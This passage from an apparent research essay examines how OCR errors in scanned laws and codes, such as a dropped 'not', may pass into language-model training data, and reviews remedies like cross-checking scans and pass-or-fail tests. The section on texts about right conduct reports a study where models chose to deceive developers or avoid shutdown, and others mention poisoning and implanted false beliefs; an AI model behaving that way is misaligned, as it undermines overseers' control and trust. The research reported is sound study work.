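Although the clean transcript raised accuracy on average, it also lowered it on some questions. On the 129 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could already answer from the image alone, the transcript reduced its accuracy by 8.5 points, while on the other 88 it raised accuracy by 38.6 points. The models evidently relied on the transcript even when they could have done better without it.

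In a separate test on scanned forms, the models ignored transcripts with scrambled text. This fits the distinction between visible and silent errors, since a model can recognise gibberish and use the image instead, but a wrong number in a fluent transcript is harder to detect. The two tests used different documents and tasks, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

### When models write training text from documents

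These experiments matter for training when developers use a model to turn extracted documents into new training text. The model might summarise a statute, rewrite it in simpler language or write questions and answers about it. The extracted text is in the model's prompt, much as in the tests above, and the output becomes training data for another model. Developers increasingly use such synthetic text, and Hugging Face describes it as one of the few options it saw once ordinary web pages ran short.

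MultiOCR-QA is a small example of errors in source text carrying over into generated data. Piryani and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B to write most of their questions and answers. Native speakers rated 100 pairs in each language from 1 to 5, and the average for correctness was 3.75 in English and 3.30 in French but only 1.59 in German. The team attributes the low German score to the many errors left in the German source text. Old German may also have been harder for the model, so these errors may not explain the whole difference.

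Generated text can also make an error harder to notice. Suppose "The officer shall not disclose the record" is extracted as "The officer fhall disclose the record". A capable model that reads this will probably write "shall" in its answer. The new text will then state the wrong rule without the misspelling that might have made someone check the page.

*Introducing talkie* describes how Levine and colleagues taught talkie-1930 to hold a conversation by training it on pairs of instructions and responses made from old reference works, including etiquette manuals. If OCR dropped the "not" from a manual's advice that a guest should not arrive early, a pair made from that page could teach the model to recommend arriving early. The team doesn't report any such error, and nobody appears to have counted reversed rules in a synthetic training set.

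Some developers prefer to keep visible OCR errors. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes an assistant for exploring civil rights archives, many of them handwritten. Its developers kept the existing error-filled OCR transcripts instead of making new ones with VLMs, reasoning that "a loss of information is preferable to the fabrication of information". They still corrected common misreadings and discarded transcripts with too little recognisable language.

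Synthetic text can also multiply an error. MultiOCR-QA has an average of six questions for each French paragraph and more than four for each German one. If a developer wrote that many questions about a damaged ordinance, several of the answers could depend on the missing "not". Near-duplicate removal would probably keep them all, because each would state the wrong rule in different words.

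## Whether a model learns a wrong rule from a damaged document

The best-documented case of a digitisation error appearing in a language model's output is "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that describes no real technique. Nobody has traced a rule reversed by such an error in the same way, so the evidence about rules comes from separate experiments on how models learn repeated, contradictory, negated and false statements.

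### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on wastewater and, in November 2022, flagged it on PubPeer, a forum for discussing published research. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, published in February 2025, reports a possible origin suggested by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them. Magazinov speculated that an AI model had learned the phrase from the digitised article and repeated it in machine-written text, which other papers then plagiarised.

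Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, an article for The Conversation, tested part of this idea. They gave a series of models snippets of two 1950s papers with merged columns, both from *Bacteriological Reviews*, to see how each model would continue the text. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, released in 2020, produced it consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase.

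Snoswell and colleagues then compared what developers had disclosed about each model's training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* explains that they could trace it there only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

The conclusion is plausible, but the models also differed in size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and larger models memorise rarer text. GPT-2 might have failed to reproduce the phrase even if it had been trained on it. The test also does not show how many copies of the badly digitised papers were in GPT-3's training data.

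The phrase may also have originated in a Persian typo, a possibility Retraction Watch raised in a follow-up later in February 2025. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. The phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. According to Retraction Watch's first report, the publisher MDPI corrected an affected article by changing "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy", which supports this explanation.

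Both explanations may be partly right. When given text from the 1950s papers, models continued it with the phrase, as expected if they had been trained on the merged columns. But a translation error could account for many of the 22 papers that Google Scholar listed in April 2025, since most of the articles Magazinov found had authors from Iran. So the evidence that a bad scan reached the models is stronger than the evidence that the models put the phrase into scientific papers.

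People found this error because it was absurd. Freethink points out that researchers can use this method only for an error they already suspect. If a model wrote "may disclose" where an old ordinance reads "may not disclose", nobody would have a reason to suspect an error.

### Why repetition protects famous rules

A well-known rule appears in many documents, and most copies of it are correct. If extraction damages a few copies, it will usually damage them in different ways, so no single wrong version should appear nearly as often as the right one.

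Suppose that each scan of a rule has a 2% chance of losing its "not". This figure is an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rate. A rule with 50 independent scans will have an average of 49 correct copies and one reversed copy, and the chance that half or more are reversed is less than 1 in 10²⁸. If a rule has only one scan, there is a 2% chance that the collection contains only the reversed version.

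In a collection with 1,000 rules of each kind, the well-known rules will produce about 1,000 reversed copies and the rare ones only about 20. But all the rules with no correct copy will be among the rare rules that produced those 20. A count of errors across the collection would therefore be a very poor measure of how many rules a model could learn wrongly.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a version of the repetition argument with mathematics. The training data contained 5,000 problems, each with a correct solution and at least one wrong one. In some versions of the data, every wrong solution had its own random error. In another, one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type.

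Krestnikov measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the same process could have generated:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of the wrong solutions)

A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would have a share of 50% if each problem had one correct and one wrong solution. These are the results for a model with 86 million parameters:

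| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share expected from frequency | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with a random error | 50% | 59.0% |
| 2, with different random errors | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4, with different random errors | 20% | 36.1% |
| 1, from a consistent false rule | 50% | 48.8% |

The rows with two and four errors cover a slightly broader set of problems. In all three rows with random errors, the correct solution did better than its frequency would predict. It had no advantage over the consistent error, and did slightly worse there because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. The correct solution did have some advantage over one consistent error of a different kind, at 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

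The frequency of consistent errors made a large difference. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90%.

The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs and applied one fixed set of substitutions to half of the text, so every "France" in that half became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraphs in only 46 to 49% of pairs, no better than chance.

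These are small models, and a false rule that applies to thousands of problems is a more regular pattern than a "not" missing from one ordinance. Still, the results support both parts of the repetition argument. Models are less likely to learn scattered errors, and training has no general bias toward the truth that would keep them from learning the same error repeated many times.

### Four ways repetition can fail

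The example of 50 copies assumes that each scan is independent and that every copy reaches the model. The table shows what happens in other cases.

| Copies of the rule before processing | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| 50 independent scans | about 49 correct, 1 reversed |
| 1 scan | 98% chance of a correct copy, 2% chance of a reversed one |
| 10 correct copies and 40 taken from one bad scan | 10 correct, 40 reversed |
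| 49 identical correct copies and 1 reversed, followed by duplicate removal | one copy, with an even chance that it is reversed |
| 50 correct scans, all read by a model that always rewrites the operative words | 50 reversed |

A document with only one scan is probably the most common of these exceptions, because many local ordinances, superseded regulations and old professional codes have only one version online, if any.

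Copies of one bad scan are dangerous because they look like independent evidence. The 1928 misprint likewise seemed better supported than it was after five court decisions took the wrong word from earlier decisions that had misquoted the Supreme Court. In the table's example, 80% of the copies are wrong. At that proportion, Krestnikov's model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

Duplicate removal may help if the 40 bad copies are identical, but it won't help much if 40 otherwise different documents quote the bad text.

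Duplicate removal is also an exception to the argument. In the table's fourth case, exact matching and then MinHash reduce the 50 copies to one, so the 49 correct copies give the rule almost no protection.

The remaining exception is a bias that all the transcriptions share. If 50 libraries scan a rule separately but one vision-language model (VLM) transcribes all the scans, its errors won't be independent. The average rewriting rates measured so far would do little harm. At the rate estimated for olmOCR 2, about 3% of scrambled words, one or two of the 50 copies would change. But a model with a low average rate can still change particular words nearly every time. In the DAISY Consortium's comparison, Marker turned "denturist" into "dentist" in all seven runs. If a model did the same to an unusual time limit, more scans would only add more copies of the wrong limit.

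Models may also be more likely to learn a wrong version if it reads well. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models trained on conflicting information favoured the version with more formal and polished text. If the same is true of scanned laws, a model could learn the wrong rule from a clean transcription that is missing the word "not", even if its training data also includes an old OCR copy that has the word but contains dozens of misspellings.

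### How often a statement must appear

A single damaged copy can do harm only if the model learns something from it. Models learn some statements after one exposure, but usually need many more to recall a fact reliably.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each item appeared a randomly chosen 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. For three of the tests, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on it.

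Sixteen copies of a made-up biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to supply missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest of it. When the prompt gave only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. A model might likewise complete a section of an ordinance correctly from its opening words but fail to answer a plain question about it.

The amount of training text mattered as well as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues' models remembered the same insertions less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,240 copies in a modern collection of 14 trillion. The real number is probably lower, because the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one, and today's leading models are larger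 still.

Timing also mattered. The final model did not retain inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout. Developers often save their best documents for the later stages, as K2-V2's did with long texts from the Harvard books, so an error in one of those documents may have more effect than the same error in an ordinary web file.

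Other experiments suggest that more exposures are needed. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 360-million-parameter models trained on invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The gap between 16 and 1,000 exposures is probably due to both the smaller models and the harder test, since a question gives a model less help than the surrounding text does.

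Exposures are harder to count in real training data, so researchers use substitutes such as citation counts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) checked more than 8,900 scholarly references produced by 38 models. Across 16 of these models, parameter count and the topic's prominence in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model recalled a paper's details more accurately the more citations the paper had, until accuracy levelled off. If court decisions follow the same pattern, models will recall landmark cases far more accurately than obscure ones.

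Still, frequency does not fully predict whether a model learns a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

Given these results, a single bad scan is less worrying than the repetition argument implies. A model that reads an obscure ordinance once will probably remember little of it, whether or not the scan kept the word "not". The model may still answer a question about that ordinance incorrectly, but it is more likely to have guessed from similar laws than to have learned the error.

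Moderately well-known rules therefore seem most at risk, including those that appear often enough for a model to learn them but whose copies mostly come from one source. Synthetic data could move an obscure rule into this group by restating one damaged document in many questions and summaries. Wei and colleagues found that the larger model answered questions from the person's name alone better after training on many paraphrases of a biography than after training on exact copies.

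### Whether models take in the "not"

Experiments with prompts suggest that models detect the word "not" but often fail to use it. A lost "not" would matter less if models were largely insensitive to the word.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differed only in a negation, as in "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each prompt, they checked whether the model scored the correct answer higher than the other prompt's answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

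The models were right on 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negative ones. They sometimes gave "bird" as the completion for the prompt about an animal that cannot fly. Adding the negation still moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, but often by too little to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which favours words commonly associated with the topic even when the prompt contains "not". Switching off some of the attention in these layers raised accuracy on the negative prompts to between 64 and 69%. They traced this shortcut to pretraining.

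Newer models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested recent open and commercial models and found that they gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Neither study trained models on negated documents, so the results don't directly show what a model learns from "The officer shall not disclose the record". They do suggest that a model could give the wrong answer about a rule even after training on a perfect copy. To show that a scanning error caused a wrong answer, researchers would need to compare the model with one trained on the correct text.

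The word "not" probably affects different tasks differently. In pretraining, its absence directly changes what the model learns to write after "shall". To answer "May the officer release this file?", a model must combine the negation with the rest of the rule, which the tested models struggled to do.

Models may also confuse texts that differ by a small but decisive detail. WinoGrande, one of the tests that Wei and colleagues inserted into their training data, contains pairs of almost identical sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. After training on one sentence of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. They had apparently learned to match the answer to the general wording and ignored the detail that should have changed it. A model that has learned one version of a rule might similarly overlook a "not" in the other.

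If the training text gives a threshold as "80 years" instead of "30 years", a model can learn the wrong number in the same way as any other fact.

### Repeating a wrong rule and acting on it

A model can misreport a rule when a person asks about it. A model working as an agent might also apply the wrong rule without stating it, for example by releasing a confidential record or writing software that deletes files too soon. These mistakes are harder to notice than a wrong answer, and evidence that a model misreports a rule doesn't prove that it will misapply the rule.

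Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested both with 24 false facts. For each fact, they had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. They then continued training Llama 3.3 70B, a finished model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the 24 false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or creating a web page with a recipe tested whether the model would use the false fact as well as repeat it. Across all 24, the trained models generally used the false information in such tasks, except when it contradicted basic knowledge.

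The models also usually stuck to plausible falsehoods when told that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against the falsehoods for four turns. Models given a false fact in the prompt used it in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. A user may therefore find it harder to correct an error that a model learned in training than one in a document it has just read.

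A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called the claim false when asked to criticise a text that made it. Asking a model to state a rule may therefore not reveal that it would apply a wrong version in a task.

A reversed rule in an obscure ordinance resembles the plausible facts in this study, because little else in the training data contradicts it. "Thou shalt commit adultery" is closer to the study's inverse cube law, since many other texts give the correct commandment.

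*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a test with documents claiming that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they had rejected. The test used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, to reverse this one fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each of 25 facts. In both cases, every document for a given fact deliberately supported the same falsehood. One faulty gazette provides far less support, so the experiments show that a model can act on false information from documents, but they do not show that a scanning error is likely to make it do so.

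Far fewer documents can sometimes be enough. Krestnikov cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues on deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text in training data. The number of planted documents needed to affect a model stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew.

This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that more training text weakens a model's memory of inserted passages. The two effects may be compatible, since larger models also need fewer copies to memorize a passage. Poisoned documents are also designed to teach one unusual response that nothing else in the data competes with, whereas a damaged rule usually competes with correct copies or similar rules.

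### Texts about right conduct

A model trained on a code of ethics might adopt its standard of conduct as well as learn what the code says. The best available evidence comes from training models on accounts of how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI.

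They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios that offered a choice between acceptable conduct and a harmful alternative, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. For two models, they added synthetic accounts of AI systems facing similar choices, which made up about 1% of the training text. They wrote no such accounts for 1,503 of the scenarios, to check whether any effect carried over to those scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

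| Training data | Scenarios with related accounts | Scenarios without related accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of harmful AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples extended to new scenarios. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run for each kind of data, so a difference as small as that between 45% and 51% may partly be due to chance variation between runs.

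Later training reduced the effects but didn't remove them. All four models went through the same two stages, one on example conversations and one on pairs of better and worse responses. After this training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The model trained with bad examples ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in later training. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

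The later training stages probably correct only the conduct they cover. In the study by Tice and colleagues, much of the safety material in these stages dealt with dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test scenarios were about deception and power. They attribute the slight worsening of the model trained on good examples to this mismatch. Ordinary safety training would presumably do even less to correct a wrong retention period that a model learned from a records policy.

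The scenarios were simple choices between two written options, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Its further training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. So the figures may not apply to a current commercial model acting on its own over many steps.

These accounts also differ greatly from a damaged code of ethics. The added accounts totaled 5.5 billion tokens and explained why the AI had chosen one action over the other. If a single "not" were removed from such an account, the reasons would remain and contradict the altered sentence. A bare list of professional duties has no reasons to contradict the error, but it also gives a model much less text to learn from.

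### The link that nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on a set of legal or ethical documents and another on the same set with some rules reversed, then compared what the models say and do. The evidence that a reversed rule in a training document affects a model's conduct is therefore indirect, and comes from studies that used invented facts, mathematical problems and accounts of AI behaviour.

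The tools for such a test mostly exist. Researchers could insert invented ordinances into training data at known frequencies, as Wei and colleagues did with biographies, and vary how many copies lacked a "not". *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared competing answers by continuing to train a model on biographies with contradictory details, such as two different universities for the same person, and tracking the model's internal scores for both answers. An experiment on rules would also need a practical task, such as handling a request for a confidential record, because a model may state one rule and apply another.

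The compute required is an obstacle to doing this at full scale. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Continuing to train an existing model would take much less compute, but it would put the reversed rules at the end of training, when texts have the most influence. It would therefore probably overstate the effect of an error in the middle of pretraining.

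## Finding and repairing errors in rules

A team that wants reliable rules in its training data can avoid extraction, compare readings, correct the text, test its tools or keep better records. The table lists these options roughly in the order a team would try them.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official structured text | Nearly all extraction errors | Rules that survive only as scans | Matching each document to the right version |
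| Several scans of one work | Errors in only one scan | Works with a single scan | Aligning texts and checking page images |
| Two unlike engines | Errors by only one engine | Damage that misleads both | A second transcription |
| Correction by a language model | Visible misspellings | Most fluent errors | New silent errors |
| Pass-or-fail tests | Weaknesses of an extraction tool | Errors on untested pages | Writing the tests |
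| Correction records | Edits that need review or reversal | Errors that nobody edited | Storage and review |

### Official structured text

Some legislatures publish laws in XML, a format that labels each part of a text. A section's number, heading and wording have separate labels, and so do the words a bill deletes or adds. A program can use these labels to leave out deleted words without having to recognise a line drawn through them.

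Bansal and colleagues name two standards for legislation in this form: USLM, which the US government uses, and Akoma Ntoso, which is international. The United States Code is available in USLM, and the British site legislation.gov.uk offers Acts in XML. Courts vary more in the formats they offer, and many supply only PDFs.

Official text that replaces a scan has to be the same version of the law. Legal databases often give the current wording, so replacing a scan of a 1950 statute with their text could swap the old rule for today's. The cleaning program must also correctly handle labels that mark deleted words, because stripping out only the labels puts those words back into the law as ordinary text.

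The biggest limitation of checking scans against structured versions is that these versions are least likely to exist for local ordinances and old professional codes, which also often have only one scan. An official file for an old law may itself come from OCR, so a structured format doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Comparing several scans

If two libraries scanned the same book, a good place to look for errors is where their texts differ. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (Kim, Pethe and colleagues, 2021) did this with English fiction, using 19,347 texts from Project Gutenberg (a library of free e-books) and 96,635 from HathiTrust.

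Two texts counted as the same book if at least half of their five-word sequences matched. Comparing whole books word by word would have taken too long, so the software first found words that occur only once in each copy, such as "rampacious" in *Oliver Twist*. It lined these up and then compared the short stretches between them. This comparison found about 8.4 million differences.

Kim and colleagues compared several methods of choosing the better reading with human judgements on a sample of 1,000 sentence pairs, leaving out 93 that people found ambiguous. Choosing the sentence with more dictionary words agreed with the human judgements 71.2% of the time, while choosing the sentence to which GPT-2 assigned the higher probability agreed 85.3% of the time.

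Dictionary checks and language models are not suitable for deciding what a rule says. If one scan has "shall not disclose" and the other has "shall disclose", a dictionary check would accept both, and a language model would favour the more common wording. Software should flag such differences for a person to resolve by checking the page images.

Most differences between versions of a text, such as "fhall" against "shall", can easily be resolved automatically. Reviewers should check those where both readings make sense and at least one contains an operative word or figure. Some of these will be real amendments between editions, which reviewers should leave alone.

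The comparison has to happen before duplicate removal, which may delete the only copy that differs. It also works less well on scans with more errors. Depending on how the software counts overlap, a 50% cutoff could fail to match two scans of the same text if each has 5% of its words wrong.

### Reading one scan with two engines

If there is only one scan, a team can run two different recognition systems on it and compare the results. A conventional engine and a vision-language model (VLM) make a good pair because the engine tends to confuse similar shapes, while the VLM tends to output likely words. To limit the work, a person checks only the differences that involve an operative word.

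Suppose a collection has 10,000 operative words, and one engine misreads 1% of them and the other 0.5%. If the errors are independent, the engines will disagree on about 150 words, and both will misread the same word on average once in every two such collections. A person who checks those 150 words will find almost every error.

But errors aren't fully independent, because both engines read the same image. If a blot turns 20 of the 3s into convincing 8s, both engines will probably read "80" for "30", and comparing their outputs won't reveal any of those 20 errors. That is 40 times as many undetected errors as expected if errors were independent. Both engines can also miss a word hidden in the binding, or copy a repealed sentence without its strikethrough.

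Two VLMs are a weaker pair for cross-checking because they have learned much the same common phrases, and one may have been trained on the other's transcriptions. A VLM that receives the old text layer as a hint doesn't provide an independent reading of that page either.

Many scans already have a text layer produced by an older OCR engine, so comparing two readings requires only one new run, with a VLM. Checking the disagreements would probably cost more than that run. Old text layers contain so many errors that a team would need to ignore most disagreements, and if it checked only those involving a list of operative words, it would still miss "office" for "officer".

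No published study appears to have measured how many reversed rules this method finds.

### Correcting text with a language model

A language model can also correct OCR text without seeing the page, which is useful because many libraries can't afford to process their scans again. *Post-OCR-Correction* (2024) describes about a billion words that Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, corrected this way and released. The text comes from old newspapers and books, with 438 million words in French, 301 million in English, 144 million in Italian and 97 million in German.

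Many of the repairs are impressive, but in some examples the model added details that the OCR text doesn't support. An 1890 report of a fire in Nebraska gives the time as "2M" in the OCR text and "2:30" in the corrected version. The fire may have started at 2:30, but the OCR text contains no 30. In another example, the model translated a damaged English article into French and changed a volume of more than four hundred pages into one of "four and a half hours" with eight pages. Pleias advised against using the corrected text directly.

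*OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18th-century English books and on Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918. The table gives the reduction in character error rate (CER) for four of the models. A negative figure means the model made the text worse.

| Model | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 11.9% |
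| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 35.6% | −19.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −14.9% | −76.5% |

Six of the seven models improved the English text, but only GPT-4o improved the Finnish, and not by enough to be useful in practice. None of the open models officially supported Finnish.

The scores depend heavily on what counts as an error. Kanerva and colleagues ignored differences between old and modern letters, such as the long s. If those differences count as errors, GPT-4o's improvement in English falls to 34.9%, and its corrections leave the Finnish text 10.1% worse than no correction would.

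Newer models have done better, though not reliably. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) found consistent gains on historical newspapers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max, but the smaller Qwen3 32B raised the character error rate of one engine's output from 3.66% to 4.80%. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found no systematic improvement and judged correction counterproductive where scholars need a faithful copy.

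*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results. Four teams corrected old newspapers and books in English, French and German. The winning system, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, reduced the error rate from 2.26% to 0.50%. It had extra training on about 80 billion tokens, including historical documents from the library.

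That is a large improvement, but the gain was small where the text was already good. On the cleanest test set, the best system reduced the error rate only from 0.40% to 0.29%. The organisers describe unnecessary changes to nearly clean text as a recurring problem. They also excluded documents with a CER above 15% and ignored capitals and punctuation in scoring, so the results don't cover the worst scans or errors in commas.

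### Which score suits a corrected rule

Backer and Hyman (2025) argue in *Bootstrapping AI* that standard error rates often underestimate the benefit of correction. In their work on letters by the American labour leader Samuel Gompers, one correction model raised the average character error rate from 20.1% to 30.3%, yet its output was more useful for finding names.

They recommend precision, the share of words in the output that also occur in the correct text:

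precision = correct words in the output / all words in the output

By this measure, the same model scored 92.6%, close to the best systems that read the page image. Backer and Hyman reason that historians expect sources to have gaps but can't accept invented text.

Precision, the share of extracted words that appear in the correct text, has a serious flaw for rules because missing words don't lower it. If "The tenant shall not sublet the flat" loses its "not", all six remaining words are in the correct text, so precision is 100%. An invented exception would lower precision, but a missing one would not. A team could use precision alongside a check for missing operative words, but not in place of that check.

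### When a correction hides an error

The main objection to automatic correction is that it can replace an obvious error with one that is harder to notice. Kim and colleagues trained a model to correct books with only one scan. In one example, the OCR text has "eradle", which most readers would recognise as "cradle", but the model proposed "robe". In another, it proposed "find" for "seck", which should be "seek".

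On average, the method corrected 61.3 errors per book and introduced 9.6. This ratio of more than six to one is less favourable if the new errors are harder to notice. On the severity scale used for semCER, an obvious misspelling counts as 0.25 and a fluent but false word as 1. If all the corrected errors were obvious misspellings and all the new ones were fluent false words, correction would remove 15.3 points of damage per book and add 9.6. In a collection of rules, where a reader could repair most of the misspellings anyway, correction might not be worth the risk of adding false words.

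A confidence threshold can filter out wrong corrections. Kim and colleagues accepted only corrections that scored at least 0.95, which would have blocked the wrong corrections "robe" (0.263) and "find" (0.512), while the correct change from "tlie" to "the" scored 0.998. But the score measures only the model's confidence in its wording. A model could give a very high score to the usual 30 days as the correction for a damaged time limit, even if the original rule set a different one.

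Another approach is to check each edit after the model has made it. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, uses one model to rewrite a passage and a much smaller one to accept or reverse each change. In an initial experiment, Qwen3-8B received the exact locations of the errors and had to replace each one separately, and the error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. Reversing the unnecessary edits in a complete rewrite gave better results.

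The filter reduced the error rate for all five rewriting models in the main test, by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points. But it raised the error rate of the competition's winning system from 0.50% to 0.65%, because most of the edits the filter reversed were correct. The filter learned from character error rates, so it gives no special protection to the word "not".

Fonseca Cacho also combined the edits of four models and set a much lower threshold for accepting an edit if several of them proposed it. This reduced the error rate to 0.69%, compared with 0.85% for one of the models with the filter alone. Agreement between models is useful evidence, but here too it can't reveal an error they all share.

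A stricter policy seems sensible for legal text. Software could correct "fhall" to "shall" automatically, because "f" is a known misreading of "s" and no other word fits. But someone would have to check the page image before the software changed a valid "not", "may", "unless" or figure, or filled in a damaged one. Some visible errors would remain, but a reader or a later program could still find them.

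### Pass-or-fail tests

Average error rates don't show whether a rule has been reversed, so it makes sense to test for specific words. olmOCR-Bench does this for document transcription in general. It contains 7,010 tests on 1,402 PDF pages, according to Voxel51's *olmocr bench*. Each is a pass-or-fail check that, for example, a phrase is present, a header is absent, two sentences are in the right order or a table cell has the right neighbour.

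*olmOCR 2* explains that edit distance can give a misleading score when text moves. Placing a caption before or after a paragraph may be equally acceptable, but one placement can score much worse than the other. A caption that interrupts the paragraph is a real error, yet it can score better than a harmless move. A test that checks whether the paragraph is uninterrupted passes both acceptable placements and fails the interrupted one.

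The benchmark's ordinary tests can miss a lost "not". According to its documentation, as reproduced by Mintlify, they allow small variations, and one example sets the similarity threshold at 0.9. "The officer shall not disclose the record" has 41 characters. Dropping "not" and a space removes four of them, which leaves a similarity of about 0.90 by a simple edit count, just enough to pass. In a longer sentence, the same loss would pass easily.

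Tests for rules should therefore require an exact match and also look for the most dangerous wrong version:

| Part of the page | The output must contain | The output must not contain |
|---|---|---|
| A ban | "shall not disclose the record" | "shall disclose the record" |
| A time limit | "for 30 years" | "for" followed by another number of years |
| An exception | "disclose the record unless the court orders it" | the exception after section 15 |
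| A table of speed limits | an empty town cell for lorries | "50" in that cell |
| A struck-out sentence | the sentence marked as deleted | the same sentence as ordinary text |

The right-hand column matters when a page contains both versions, as an amending bill can. Before applying it, the test writer has to check that the forbidden phrase doesn't legitimately appear elsewhere on the page.

These tests measure a tool's accuracy on sample pages whose correct text is known, so they can't find errors in the rest of a collection. The sample also has to be large. A tool that loses one "not" in every 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A team that wants reasonable assurance of a lower rate would need about 3,000 tests, preferably from many different documents.

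Writing tests by hand is slow. *olmOCR 2* describes a cheaper method. Claude Sonnet 4 recreates a real page as HTML, the code used for web pages. Software then turns the HTML into a new page image and derives the tests from the HTML. If Claude misreads the original, the tests are still valid because the new page contains the same misreading. This method produced 30,381 tests from 2,186 pages at about $0.12 a page. It could also produce pages with unusual bans and time limits, which FaithC4 left out.

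Old scans remain difficult to extract accurately. The best tool in *olmOCR 2*'s comparison, Chandra OCR, passed 83.1% of tests overall but only 50.4% of those on old scans. Its successor, Chandra OCR 2, scored 85.9% overall and 49.8% on old scans, according to CodeSOTA's *olmOCR-Bench*. Overall scores can therefore rise without tools becoming more reliable on old statutes.

Some checks don't require a correct copy of the text and can run on a whole collection. Legal drafters often write a number twice, as in "ten (10) days". If the extracted text has "ten (18) days", at least one of the numbers is wrong. Software can also look for gaps in section numbers and for references to sections that don't exist. These checks require few resources, but they can't detect a missing "not".

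### Recording each correction

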